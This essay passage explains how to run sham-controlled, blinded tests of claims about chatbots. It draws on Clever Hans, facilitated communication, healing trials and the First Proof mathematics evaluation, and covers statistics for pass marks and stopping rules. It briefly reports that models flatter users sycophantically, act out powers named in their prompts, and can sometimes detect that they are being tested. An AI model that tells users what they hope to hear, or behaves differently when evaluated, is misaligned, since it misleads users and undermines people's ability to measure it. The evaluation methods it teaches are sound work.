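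The colonoscopy trial shows that a real ability can beat a sham, although critics sometimes say sham controls are rigged against unusual claims, and most of the healing trials above found no clear benefit. The trial also tested the detector on its intended task, helping a doctor find adenomas. In user studies, researchers have instead used sham AI to measure the effect of believing in a system. Villa, Welsch and Denisova (2024) made this problem the subject of a workshop in *Evaluating Interactive AI*.

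### Sham prompts

Suppose a user says that a 400-word prompt awakens a hidden self in a chatbot and makes it better at logic puzzles. The user should first mark the part of the prompt they consider essential. The tester can then write a sham prompt of the same length and intensity that leaves out that part, and the user can object to the sham before the test.

| Part of the prompt | User's version | Sham version |
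|---|---|---|
| Name | "You are Nova" | "You are Vega" |
| Story | 300 words about a mind waking from a long sleep | 300 words about a ship returning from a long voyage |
| Key | A phrase that is said to release the hidden self | An equally solemn phrase that the user agrees has no power |
| Practical advice | "Check each step before you answer" | The same sentence |

Both versions should include the practical advice because it could help any model, awakened or not, just as the touch in hands-on Reiki may help patients whether or not any energy flows. If both versions beat the plain model by the same amount, the likely reason is the advice or the general drama. If only the user's version beats it, the key is worth investigating further.

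The user may complain that the ship story awakened the model by accident. As with the sham nurses, that would mean the special phrase isn't needed. The complaint would also be hard to take seriously if the user had approved the sham beforehand.

In *Prompting Science Report 3* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School tested the popular belief that threatening a model or offering it a tip unlocks better performance. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had recommended threats. The researchers gave several models difficult multiple-choice questions with and without such prompts, and neither threats nor tips generally made a significant difference to the overall score.

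However, a prompt could make a model much more accurate on one question and much less accurate on another, and it was hard to predict which. This may explain why people believe in these prompts. Someone might threaten a chatbot, see it solve a problem it had just failed, and conclude that threats work. The improvement would be real, but they would have seen it on only one question.

*Prompting Science Report 4* (2025), from the same group, comes closer to using a sham. It tested whether telling a model that it is an expert makes its answers more accurate. Some prompts matched the expert to the question, such as a physics expert for physics questions, while others did not, such as a physics expert for law questions. A mismatched prompt makes a good sham because it has the same form and flattery as a matched one but names the wrong expertise.

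Telling models to answer as an expert in the right field did not significantly improve accuracy, except with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Telling them to answer as an expert in the wrong field made little difference and sometimes lowered accuracy. The researchers also told models to answer as a layperson, a young child or a toddler, which generally lowered accuracy. If they had compared the physics expert prompt only with the toddler prompt, and not with a plain prompt, it would have looked powerful, just as Therapeutic Touch did beside a mock treatment that upset the babies.

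Both reports used multiple-choice questions and models that have since been replaced, so a prompt might still work on another task or model. They also show that such a test takes little effort. A tester can start by comparing the user's prompt with no prompt, and write shams only if the prompt seems to help.

### An ordinary model with the same manner

Some claims are about a whole model. A company might say that its specially trained assistant can spot lies in written statements, or a user might say the same of a chatbot after months of conversation. The natural sham is an ordinary model that behaves like the special one. It should have the same name, tone and typical length of answer, and take about as long to reply. If the special model's answers include phrases like "I sense tension" about a statement, the ordinary model's answers should too.

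The ordinary model should also get the same tools and background information. A chatbot with months of notes about a user's friends may be good at spotting their lies because of those notes. Giving the notes to the ordinary model would test whether they explain the chatbot's success. This sham is fair only if the claim is about the chatbot's special nature. If the user claims only that the chatbot has learned from the notes, the notes are the active ingredient and the sham should lack them.

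As with Mansour's look-alikes, the tester should check the imitation before the main test by showing people replies from both models and asking which replies came from the special model. The replies should be on a topic unrelated to the claimed ability, such as recipes. If people judged replies about lies, they might recognize the special model because it was right more often, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the imitation was poor.

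### Null items

Claims to detect something need a different kind of sham. To test a claim that an AI system can find security flaws in software, the tester can include null items, which are code samples with no flaw to find. Patched code is ideal because it can be almost identical to the flawed version.

Suppose a model examines 50 flawed programs and reports a flaw in 45 of them, which looks like a 90% success rate. If it also reports a flaw in 40 of the 50 fixed versions, its reports are very weak evidence, because it is only 1.125 times as likely to report a flaw in a flawed program as in a fixed one (90% divided by 80%). If 1% of programs have such a flaw, a report raises the chance that a program is flawed from 1% to about 1.1%. Testing only the flawed programs would not have revealed this.

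In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) paired flawed pieces of code with their repaired versions and counted how often a model judged both correctly. By that strict standard, GPT-4 did about as well as random guessing. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current models, but the pairing method is worth copying.

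Null items can fail in the same ways as sham healers. A comment such as "fixed overflow" would reveal the answer, so the tester should remove comments and dates from both versions. The model may also have seen the repair during training, so recent or unpublished repairs are a better choice.

A fixed program may also contain another, unnoticed flaw, so a correct report could look like a false alarm. The tester should therefore ask the model where the flaw is and how an attacker could use it. Describing the repaired flaw is a mistake, but if the model describes a new one, someone should try the attack before marking the answer wrong.

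## Blinding the prompter, the grader and the system

A good sham is no use if the person running the test knows which version is real, or knows the right answers and gives them away. People can give answers away without meaning to and without anyone noticing. In the best-known case, questioners unknowingly cued a horse called Clever Hans to give the right answers.

### Clever Hans

In 1904 a horse in Berlin named Hans seemed able to read, spell, add and recognize musical notes. He answered mostly by tapping a hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, sincerely believed Hans had these abilities, and several other people could also get correct answers from the horse.

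In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes giving the horse each kind of problem both with a questioner who knew the answer and with one who didn't.

| Task | Questioner knew the answer | Questioner didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Tap the number on a card | 98% right (42 tests) | 8% right (49 tests) |
| Find a named word in a row of placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Add two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

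For the sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans had heard both.

Pfungst then put large blinders on Hans, who got 89% of answers right when he could see the questioner and 6% when he couldn't. Pfungst eventually noticed that Hans started tapping when questioners leaned forward slightly to watch his hoof, and stopped when they jerked their heads up a tiny amount at the right number. He could then get any answer he liked. When he told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent over until 20, Hans tapped 20. Onlookers who didn't know about the movement never noticed it, however closely they watched.

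A questioner shouldn't know which condition is being tested, even if the answers are secret. Von Osten thought that Hans could hear questions he only said to himself, and he tested this by blocking the sound, for instance with padded ear-muffs. Hans got 19 of 20 questions wrong when he supposedly couldn't hear, and all 28 right when he supposedly could. But when Pfungst repeated the tests, Hans gave some right answers in the "deaf" condition too. Hans had apparently failed von Osten's tests because von Osten knew which ones he ought to fail.

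Bystanders can leak answers too. Hans got 4 of 14 calendar questions right while his keeper, who knew the days of the week for those dates, was standing nearby. Hans failed on more distant dates, which the keeper couldn't work out.

Pfungst also shows how poor blinding can look like a success. With an earlier, smaller pair of blinders, observers couldn't tell in 39 of 108 tests whether Hans had seen the questioner, and he answered 72% of those correctly. Von Osten counted doubtful cases like these as blinded, which would have meant that Hans answered about half of the "blinded" questions correctly.

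### Typed messages and the helper's picture

In facilitated communication, a helper supports the hand or arm of someone with little or no speech while that person types. By the early 1990s, some helpers believed that people with severe autism were using it to hold long conversations. The messages could affect where someone lived or what medication they took, so it mattered whether the person or the helper was writing them.

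Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues (1993), in *An Experimental Assessment of Facilitated Communication*, tested the 12 most competent typists in an autism program, with nine helpers. The typists had to name pictures of familiar objects under three conditions. In the first, the helper supported the typing but couldn't see the picture. In the second, the typist worked without support. In the third, the typist and the helper each saw a picture, sometimes the same one and sometimes different ones.

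When the pictures differed, every correct label named the helper's picture. If the typist saw a hat and the helper saw a shoe, for example, the typed word might be "shoe" but was never "hat". *Do Critics of FC "Presume Lack of Competence"?*, a critical blog post about the study, counts 180 trials in which no answer clearly matched the typist's own card. That count presumably excludes trials with matching pictures, where a correct label could have come from either person.

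The helpers were not cheating. According to the same post, they believed firmly in the method, and the researchers had expected to find at least some evidence for it.

Defenders reply that people with autism can struggle to find words, especially under pressure. That could explain blank or wrong answers, but it can't explain why the wrong answers named the helper's picture. Showing the helper a different picture was therefore better than just hiding the picture, because it could reveal that the answers came from the helper.

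In another 1993 study, by Eberlin, McConnachie and colleagues, some helpers reported new abilities during 20 hours of training. But even after it, none of the 21 participants showed unexpected literacy when a screen kept the questions from the helper.

A later study of writing style, *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text*, found traces of both the user and the helper in facilitated texts, which challenges the view that the helper is the only author. But its methods can't separate their contributions sentence by sentence, so it doesn't show whose ideas the messages contain.

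Wheeler's design would work well for a chatbot that seems to succeed only with one devoted user. The tester gives the user an answer key in which some answers are false. If the chatbot's mistakes match the false answers more often than chance would explain, the user is supplying the answers.

### How users lead a chatbot to the answer

A follow-up question can cue a text-only chatbot, even though the chatbot can't see its user's head move. Suppose a model is guessing at random among four options, and the user asks "Are you sure?" only after a wrong answer. If the model then picks at random from the other three options, its average score rises from 25% to 50%. The user hasn't revealed the correct answer and may believe that the model corrected itself.

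Selective retries can mislead even when they give the model no information. A model that solves a problem in 20% of attempts has a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. If the user shares only the successful attempt, the model looks much more reliable than it is. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) make the same complaint about AI successes in mathematics, calling announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator".

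A prompt can also reveal the result the user hopes for. "Use your gift to tell me what this man is hiding" implies that he is hiding something. The tester can instead ask "Is this statement true or false?", which has no such implication, and still put the user's special prompt in front of it.

When a person and a model work together, it can be hard to tell whose ability the result reflects. In the experiment where Morabito and colleagues misdescribed models to their users, users of an oversold model submitted joke acronyms that stayed about twice as close to the model's own wording as those from users of an undersold one. The description may not be the only reason, because the groups mostly had different models. Either way, users of an undersold model seem to have contributed more of the wording themselves.

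### How a model can act the part

Sycophancy makes all these leaks more serious. The test with a simulated delusional user showed that the strength of sycophancy varies between models, so a result for one model may not hold for the next version, or for the same version when the prompt includes a claim that the model has awakened.

Sycophancy in the model under test is therefore worth measuring. The tester can ask each question three times in separate conversations: neutrally, with a remark that the user hopes the answer is yes, and with a remark that the user hopes it is no. Suppose the model answers yes 50% of the time to the neutral version, 70% when the user hopes for yes and 35% when the user hopes for no. The gap of 35 percentage points between the two stated hopes could easily produce an apparent ability if the prompter knows the answers.

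A model may also act out a power that its prompt describes. If the prompt is "You are Nova, and you can feel when people lie", a natural continuation is for Nova to report feeling a lie, whether or not the prompt has made the model better at detecting lies.

This resembles a placebo response, since a suggestion about a power changes what the subject reports. But a patient's expectation can last after she goes home, and it may ease her pain. The model is reacting to text in the prompt, so the effect should disappear in a new conversation without that text. Testers can use a sham prompt that promises the same power to see how much of any change comes from the promise alone.

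The model has to receive the prompt, because the prompt is what the trial is testing, but the tester can withhold which prompt is the sham, which result anyone hopes for and what the right answers are. Small clues, such as a file named "flawed_version_2", can reveal this information and should be removed too. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, so the questions should look as much like ordinary use as possible.

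### Sealed answers in First Proof

Mathematicians ran into many of these difficulties in 2026, when they tested whether AI could do research mathematics on its own. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten problems they had solved but never made public. They posted their answers online in encrypted form and released the readable versions on February 13, about a week after the problems.

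Sealing the answers like this stops people and AI systems from copying them, and stops the mathematicians from changing them after seeing what an AI produced. In their own tests, the mathematicians gave each system one attempt per problem, although they expected further interaction to produce better answers. The best public models proved only two of the ten, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*.

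OpenAI then tried an unreleased model on the problems. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company said that at least five of the model's ten proofs had a high chance of being correct. It also said that its staff had sometimes suggested retrying strategies that looked promising, asked the model to expand or clarify proofs after experts commented, and, for some problems, chosen the best of a few attempts. OpenAI acknowledged that this process was less clean than a properly controlled evaluation.

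The sealed answers couldn't prevent any of this. An expert can recognize a promising approach without having seen the official proof, and OpenAI thought that a university department with the right specialists might solve many of the problems in a week. The organizer Lauren Williams asked in Scientific American, "how do we judge how much is human and how much is AI?" The model may still have done nearly all the work, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the gap between its results and those of public models came from a better model, better software around it or human help.

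For the next round, the organizers ran every system themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a script that gave each system the ten new problems, allowed no further interaction and stopped it after 24 hours. The organizers gave the 39 solutions random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, and two or three experts graded each one without knowing which system had produced it. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that the people running the systems knew them only as A, B, C and D.

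The one remaining weakness was that the editors, who turned the experts' reports into final verdicts, could see which system was which. They published the reports and their reasoning, so readers can look for favoritism, but blinding the editors too would have been easy.

The organizers tested five more systems in October 2026, again with one attempt per problem and blinded graders. The best system, ProofCouncil, which combines several public models, solved 9 of the 10 problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 7 by itself (First Proof, 2026). First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) page links to the prompts and logs. These results are good evidence against the claim that strict controls stop an AI from showing what it can do.

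### A procedure for blinding an AI test

The following procedure would suit the claim that a special prompt gives a chatbot a hidden ability.

1. **Write everything first.** The claimant writes the special prompt without seeing the questions. The tester writes the questions, the sham prompt, the number of attempts and any follow-up message. Only then does a program randomly assign the runs, so nobody can tailor the wording to one version.
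2. **Seal the answers.** The person who wrote the questions encrypts the answer key and gives a copy to both sides. Publishing a hash also works. This is a short code computed from the file, which will no longer match if anyone changes the file. If the answers are as simple as "yes" or "no", the file needs some long random text too, or people could hash every possible key and see which one matches.
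3. **Let a script run the test.** It sends each prompt in a new conversation with memory off, and saves every output, including refusals and failures. If a person has to do this, they should be someone who doesn't know the answers or which prompt is the sham.
4. **Shuffle the outputs.** Another script removes names and gives each output a random code. The real, sham and plain versions go into one pile.
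5. **Score once.** The grader follows written rules and hands in all the scores before anyone reveals the codes. If two graders disagree, a third decides, also blind. Nobody gets to reconsider a score after learning which version it helps.
6. **Blind the analyst.** The analyst sees only groups A, B and C, and decides what to do about missing or unreadable answers before learning which group is which.

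Blinding the analyst is easy to forget because the scores are already fixed by then, but choices made in the analysis can still change the result. In Keller and Bzdek's headache trial, the result was significant only if the researchers left out some of the sham patients. Similarly, if the special prompt in an AI test often makes the model ramble until it runs out of space, the analyst has to decide whether an unfinished answer counts as wrong. An analyst who knows which group is which may choose the rule that favors their own view.

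An LLM judge, which names and descriptions can sway too, should see each output in a new conversation, without the earlier scores.

### When style gives the model away

Deleting a model's name may not hide its identity. Developers train their models on different data and reward different habits, so models' answers can differ in phrasing, layout, length and how often they hedge. An "awakened" chatbot may be even easier to recognize if it signs its answers or talks about its feelings.

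According to Moskowitz, the First Proof referees noticed an unusual "texture" in some of the AI proofs, with plenty of citations for routine steps and less detail on the hardest ones. This might help a grader tell an AI's proof from a person's, but it wouldn't necessarily reveal which AI wrote it.

LLM judges may recognize style as well. When Saraf and colleagues showed three models unlabeled blog posts, each model chose its own post as the best 45% to 50% of the time, against the 33% expected by chance. The models may have recognized their own writing, or they may have written the kind of post they rate highly. With only ten topics, the difference could also be partly luck.

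The simplest solution is to ask for answers that leave little room for style, such as a number, a choice or a decrypted word, and let a program grade them. If the answers have to be longer, the tester can remove greetings and formatting, or have another model rewrite them all in the same style. The other model might correct a mistake or add one, so a blinded grader should compare a sample of the rewritten answers with the originals.

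### Checking that the blinding held

After handing in the scores, the grader can look at each output again and guess whether it came from the real or the sham version, with "unsure" as a third option. A common way to summarize the guesses is Bang's blinding index, which researchers calculate separately for each group:

Bang's index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ all responses, including "unsure"

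An index of 1 means every guess was right, −1 means every guess was wrong, and 0 is what random guessing would produce on average. Suppose a grader looks at 60 outputs from the real version and guesses right on 33, guesses wrong on 21 and is unsure about 6. The index is (33 − 21) ÷ 60, or 0.20.

Researchers disagree on whether that counts as successful blinding. A chiropractic trial, *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain's extended triple-network*, accepts values up to 0.30. A study of acupuncture trials, *Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes?*, treats anything from 0.20 upward as unblinded. The uncertainty matters more here than the choice of cut-off. With only sixty guesses, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.43, which is too wide to show whether the grader could do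 better than chance.

An index for one group can also be badly misleading. This happened in an acupuncture trial by Lee and colleagues, which *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* uses as an example, and in EUHEALS, the four-group distant-healing trial.

| Group | Guessed "real" | Guessed "sham" or "none" | Bang's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real acupuncture | 33 patients | 11 patients | 0.50 |
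| Sham acupuncture | 36 patients | 9 patients | −0.60 |
| Distant healing | 19% | 81% | −0.62 |
| No healing | 18% | 82% | 0.64 |

(The acupuncture figures leave out anyone who was unsure.)

The 0.50 and the 0.64 mostly reflect patients' optimism or pessimism, not serious failures of blinding. Most of the acupuncture patients thought they had the real treatment whichever one they got, and most of the EUHEALS patients thought they had received nothing, so their guesses barely depended on the truth. A grader who admired a chatbot would produce the same pattern by labeling nearly every output "real". It's therefore better to compare the groups directly. In the acupuncture trial, 75% of patients in the real group and 80% in the sham group guessed "real", so there is no sign that they could tell the difference.

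The tutorial *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* notes that there is little guidance on comparing and applying the available indices. An AI test can avoid relying on any one index by publishing the full table of guesses.

In an AI test, a grader might also guess correctly which version wrote an answer because the real version gives better answers. That would be a sign of the ability, and treating it as a leak would count the model's success against it. To check for a leak, the tester can look only at outputs that the grader marked wrong. If the grader can still tell the versions apart among those, something other than correctness is revealing them, perhaps the style. A new grader should then score the answers again with that clue removed.

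## Setting the number of trials, the outcome and the pass mark

Someone who only guesses will sometimes pass a test, and someone with a real ability will sometimes fail it. Both risks depend on the number of trials and the pass mark, so the tester should calculate them before the test begins. Emily Rosa's hidden-hand experiment is a good first example because a coin toss decided the right answer each time.

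### Eight out of ten

The chance of reaching Rosa and colleagues' pass mark of 8 out of 10 by luck is 56 in 1,024, or 5.5%. Ten two-way guesses can turn out in 1,024 equally likely ways, of which 45 contain exactly eight right answers, ten contain nine and one contains ten. Rosa and colleagues put the chance at 45 in 1,024, or about 4%. That figure leaves out nine and ten right answers, which would also have been passes.

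The slip made no difference to the outcome. Guessing should produce about 1.5 passes on average over 28 sets of ten trials. There was one pass, and the practitioner who achieved it failed the retest. A guesser would pass twice in a row only 0.3% of the time, so the retest took little effort and protected against luck.

But ten trials are too few to judge someone with a partial ability. A practitioner who could find the hand three times out of four would reach 8 out of 10 only 53% of the time. The test was fair to these practitioners because they claimed more than a partial ability. According to the theory, they should always feel the field, and someone who is right on 95% of trials would pass the test 99% of the time.

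The group's result is more informative than any one person's. Rosa and colleagues calculated that if practitioners could find the hand two times out of three, each series had less than a 5% chance of failing to detect this ability. But that calculation counted any average significantly above 5 out of 10 as detection. The team had also set a stricter mark for the group, an average above 6.7, which practitioners who were right two-thirds of the time would miss about half the time. The group averaged 4.4, so it failed by both standards. An average of 6.3 would have met the first standard but not the second, and both sides could have claimed success.

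### Worse than guessing

The practitioners were right in 123 of 280 trials, 17 fewer than the average for guessing, which is 140. The standard deviation for 280 coin tosses is about 8.4 (the square root of 280 × ½ × ½), so their total was about two standard deviations low. Guessers do that badly or worse about 2.4% of the time.

Rosa and colleagues used a one-sided test, which checks only whether the practitioners did better than chance. This suits the claim, since nobody claims to sense the wrong hand. But 140 right answers, 123 and none at all would all count equally as failures in a one-sided test. On a two-way choice, someone who is wrong every time must be getting information from somewhere, because reversing their answers would make them all correct.

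In the second series the practitioners averaged 4.08 out of 10, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.17 to 4.99, which just excludes the 5 expected by chance. A two-sided test would have found this series significantly worse than chance. Cox (2013), a nurse and statistician who has reanalyzed the data, argues that the paper's tests contradict its conclusions and complains that nobody has made JAMA withdraw it. The criticism has some merit, because describing the second series as "close to" chance understates how far below chance it was.

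It doesn't help the practitioners, however. The first series was unremarkable, so the low score in the second may have been bad luck. Their guessing habits can't explain it, since someone who always says "left" is still right half the time on average if the coin is fair. If it wasn't luck, a misleading cue seems more likely than an energy field that people feel under the wrong hand.

In an AI test, it makes sense to let only scores in the claimed direction pass, and to publish the full score either way. A model that gets 5 out of 50 yes-or-no questions right has failed, but guessing would get about 25 right, so someone should check whether the answer key is reversed.

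### Fifty questions and a pass mark of 34

Suppose a developer says its system can pick the lie from a pair of statements 75% of the time. The tester prepares 50 pairs. On average, a guesser will get 25 right and a system as good as claimed will get 37.5. The table shows how often different systems would pass.

| Pass mark (out of 50) | Guesser | System that is right 65% of the time | System that is right 75% of the time |
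|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 81% | 99% |
| 32 | 3.2% | 62% | 97% |
| 34 | 0.8% | 39% | 90% |
| 36 | 0.1% | 19% | 75% |
| 38 | 0.02% | 7% | 51% |

A pass mark of 34 is a better compromise than 38. Although 38 is 76%, close to the 75% the developer claimed, a system exactly as good as claimed would fall short of it about half the time.

A test's power is its chance of detecting a real ability. With a pass mark of 34, the power is 90% for a system that is right 75% of the time but only 39% for one that is right 65% of the time. A failure would therefore be strong evidence against the developer's claim, but it would not show that the system has no ability. To look for the weaker ability, the tester could use 150 pairs and a pass mark of 90. A guesser would then pass about 0.9% of the time and the 65% system about 91% of the time.

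Testers often skip this calculation. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that compares language models and can do the calculation. The paper cites earlier research showing that test sets of the usual size are too small to detect many of the effects researchers report as significant.

Luck matters much less when an answer is hard to guess. If a chatbot is said to break encryption, the tester can encrypt a random ten-digit number. A guess would have a 1 in 10 billion chance of being right, so one success is enough to rule out luck, though the number could still have leaked.

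### A hundred hopeful users

Suppose that 100 users each give the 50-pair test to a system that is only guessing. Each system has a 0.8% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9923¹⁰⁰, or about 54%. A user who sees a pass may have followed every rule, and can truthfully post that the system passed a test that guessers fail more than 99% of the time. Users who see a failure are unlikely to post about it.

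A retest with 50 new pairs prevents most false passes. A guesser passes both tests about once in 17,000 attempts, while a system as good as claimed does so 81% of the time. The chance that any of the 100 users sees a guesser pass both is 0.6%.

The retest has to follow a pass, as it did in Rosa's experiment, because retesting after a failure raises a guesser's chance of passing. A guesser allowed up to five attempts at Rosa's ten-trial test would have about a 25% chance of passing at least once.

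### Deciding when to stop

A user can get the same unfair advantage within one long test by checking the score repeatedly and stopping when it looks good. Suppose a user gives a system that is only guessing ten questions and accepts 8 right answers as a pass. If it fails, they extend the test to 20 questions and accept 14, and then to 30 and accept 20. The system would reach each mark, taken alone, about 5% or 6% of the time. But its chance of reaching at least one of them is about 11%, and that chance rises with every further check. With no limit on the number of questions, a guesser will eventually get a score that looks significant.

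The simplest remedy is to fix the number of trials in advance. A tester who wants to be able to stop early can instead keep a running score that starts at 1. The tester multiplies it by 1.5 after each right answer and by 0.5 after each wrong one, because a system that is right 75% of the time is 1.5 times as likely as a guesser to be right and half as likely to be wrong.

This is a fair game for a guesser, since the average of 1.5 and 0.5 is 1. A guesser therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever turning 1 into 100, however often the tester checks the results. A system as good as claimed would reach 100 after 35 to 40 questions on average, and 12 right answers in a row from the start would be enough.

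*CELEUS* (2026) applies a more elaborate version of this idea, called an e-process, to language models. It warns that ordinary confidence intervals can fail when an evaluator keeps checking them and uses the results to decide when to stop. Early stopping doesn't always save much. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten AI tests, notes that telling two closely matched models apart may take almost the full set of questions.

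Some researchers prefer Bayesian methods, which start from a prior estimate and update it with each answer. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) points out that the updated estimate is valid no matter why the tester stopped. But this doesn't keep the rate of false passes down if the tester declares success whenever the estimate looks high. The method also assumes that the model stays the same during the test and that the tester doesn't choose questions based on earlier answers. The questions should come in random order, because if the easy ones come first, stopping early will overstate the model's ability. The evaluation framework Inspect AI doesn't shuffle questions by default.

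A fixed number of questions is probably best for a public dispute about a chatbot, because it is the easiest rule to explain and leaves the least to argue about.

### Fifty answers that are not fifty trials

Rosa tossed the coin again before every trial, so a guesser's results were independent from one trial to the next. Fifty questions for a language model may not be. Suppose the tester writes only ten pairs of statements and words each pair in five ways. A model that can't spot lies may still respond the same way to all five versions of a pair, so it gets all five right or all five wrong. It then needs to guess right on only 7 of the ten pairs to reach 34 out of 50, and the chance of a false pass rises from 0.8% to 17%.

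Repeating a question causes the same problem. Twenty answers to one question show how consistently the model answers it, but give very little evidence of how it would do on other questions. *evalci* warns that treating repeated samples as independent makes a result look more precise than it is. A tester can sample each question several times, but should average those answers into one score per question and count each question as one trial.

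The error may be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If so, a score that appears to be two standard errors above chance may be only about one above it, and guessing would produce a score at least that high about one time in six.

It is a good idea to use the same questions for both when comparing two versions of a system. Suppose a chatbot with a user's special prompt and the plain chatbot answer the same 100 questions. Both get the same 60 right and the same 20 wrong. Only the special version is right on 15 others, and only the plain one is right on the remaining 5, so the scores are 75 and 65. If the two versions had answered different sets of questions, a gap at least that large would arise by luck about 6% of the time.

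Giving both versions the same questions removes the luck of one getting an easier set. The 80 questions on which they agree don't help determine which version is better. If the prompt does nothing, each of the other 20 is equally likely to favor either version, and there is only a 2% chance that at least 15 of them will favor the version with the prompt.

### Eleven outcomes in an AIDS trial

A tester who runs the right number of trials can still go wrong by choosing what to measure after seeing the results. A well-known trial of distant healing shows how hard this can be to detect from the published paper.

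In *A Randomized Double-Blind Study of the Effect of Distant Healing* (1998), Sicher, Targ and colleagues reported on 40 people with advanced AIDS in the San Francisco Bay Area. The researchers matched them in pairs by age, immune-cell count and past illnesses, then used a random number to choose which member of each pair would receive healing. Ten healers took turns on each treated patient, working from a photograph and a first name for about an hour a day, six days a week, over ten weeks. Patients didn't know which group they were in.

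Over six months, the treated patients developed 2 new AIDS-defining illnesses and the controls developed 12. The treated patients spent 10 days in the hospital, compared with 68 for the controls, and made 185 doctor visits, compared with 260. They did significantly better than the controls on 6 of the 11 outcomes.

Six significant differences out of eleven outcomes is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the outcomes measure nearly the same thing. If healing did nothing, each outcome would have about a 5% chance of a significant difference, but one very sick patient can affect several outcomes at once. A serious new illness adds to the number of illnesses and their severity, and probably to the doctor visits and days in the hospital as well.

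A common correction for testing many outcomes is Holm's procedure, which *evalci* uses. With eleven outcomes, it requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05 divided by 11, or about 0.0045, before any of them counts as significant. The smallest in this trial was 0.01, so none would count. But Holm's procedure is strict when outcomes overlap, and Sicher and colleagues used a better method by testing all eleven together. They shuffled the treatment labels 10,000 times and found an overall difference larger than the real one in only 154 shuffles, for a p-value of 0.015. This method allows for the overlap among outcomes, but it can't correct for how the researchers chose those eleven.

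In one of the six successes, the treated patients' mood improved more, but they had started out more distressed, and distressed patients in both groups tended to improve more. When the researchers adjusted for this, the difference became significant in favor of the controls. They attributed the reversal to chance, which may be right, but chance can also produce a significant result in favor of healing.

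### How the outcomes were chosen

In an earlier pilot study, 4 of the 10 control patients died and none of the 10 treated patients did, though the patients who died were older. Combination drug therapy then transformed AIDS care. Sicher and colleagues say they no longer expected a difference in deaths, so they designed the larger study around other outcomes.

Po Bronson's 2002 Wired article, "A Prayer Before Dying", gave a different account. In his account, deaths were still the planned outcome, but only one patient died. The team then looked at symptoms, quality of life, mood and immune-cell counts and found nothing in healing's favor. Next they tried hospital stays and doctor visits, which did differ between the groups. Finally, an outside doctor's suggestion led them to go back to the medical charts and count cases of 23 AIDS-related illnesses. Bronson reported that the researchers had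 already unblinded the data by then. A reviewer of the paper told him that they would have treated the study as a pilot had they known.

The two accounts agree that the new drugs made deaths nearly useless as an outcome. They disagree about whether that outcome was replaced before or after the results came in. They also disagree about blinding, since according to the paper, the doctor who reviewed the charts didn't know who had received healing. A dated, public plan would have shown when the outcome was replaced. This is hard to tell from the outcomes themselves, because all of them were sensible things to measure in people with AIDS.

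The larger follow-up is more useful than either account. Astin, Stone and colleagues (2006), in *The efficacy of distant healing for human immunodeficiency virus*, randomly assigned 156 patients to professional healers, to nurses with no experience of distant healing, or to no healing. Targ, who died in 2002, was a co-author. Neither the healers nor the nurses had a significant effect on any primary or secondary outcome.

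Even so, patients who received healing were significantly more likely than the controls to guess that they had. In the 1998 trial, researchers asked the same question just after the treatment, and fewer treated patients (9 of 19) than controls (13 of 19) thought they were receiving healing. Someone looking for a success could present the first result as evidence that patients can sense healing from a distance, but showing that they can would require a new trial with this as its one main outcome.

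Trials of prayer for heart patients followed a similar course. The computer scientist Peter Norvig, in *Evaluating Extraordinary Claims*, describes a 1988 trial by Byrd that found no effect on deaths or length of stay but a significant benefit on 6 of about 30 measures. Byrd hadn't named those six in advance. When Harris and colleagues repeated the trial, none of the six was significant. Only one of their 35 measures was significant, and chance alone would produce an average of 1.75 significant results.

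### Picking the best benchmark, prompt or transcript

Researchers who are free to adjust an analysis can find a significant result in random data, as Norvig showed by simulating a brain-scan study of distant healing. Brain scans register activity a few seconds late, so researchers have to allow for a delay. Norvig generated random numbers in place of brain activity and tried delays from 0 to 30 seconds. The healing and non-healing periods differed significantly with one delay (p = 0.03) but not with another (p = 0.95).

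Someone testing a chatbot has even more to adjust, and each attempt may take only minutes. Suppose a user tries 20 prompts on the 50 pairs of statements with a system that can only guess. The best of the 20 will score about 63% on average. If the user reports only that prompt, the system will seem to do clearly better than chance. Choosing among benchmarks can mislead in the same way. If a prompt has no effect on any of 20 unrelated benchmarks, there is still a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant improvement at the usual 5% level.

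Choosing a transcript afterward is probably the most tempting of all, because people share their most impressive conversations. A chatbot that makes ten yes-or-no guesses about a stranger has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right by luck. Across 1,000 such conversations, the chance of at least one perfect score is 62%.

People can still explore before they run a test. A user who has tried 20 prompts has good reason to start with the one that scored best, just as a pilot study can suggest which outcome to measure. But the score that led them to choose the prompt can't confirm that it works. They should write down the prompt, one benchmark and the pass mark, and then run the test on questions they didn't use to choose it.

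Testers who also want to report the earlier results as evidence need to correct for every comparison they ran, including the unfavourable ones. *evalci* makes this kind of correction when it compares several models. With 20 prompts, Holm's procedure would require the best one to reach a p-value of 0.0025 or lower. Measured against guessing on the 50 pairs, that raises the pass mark from 32 right answers to 36.

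## Interpreting a pass or a failure

Most published trials of healing have positive results, although the most careful ones usually don't. Tests of AI claims could easily produce a similar record, with many passes but few real abilities.

### The record of healing trials

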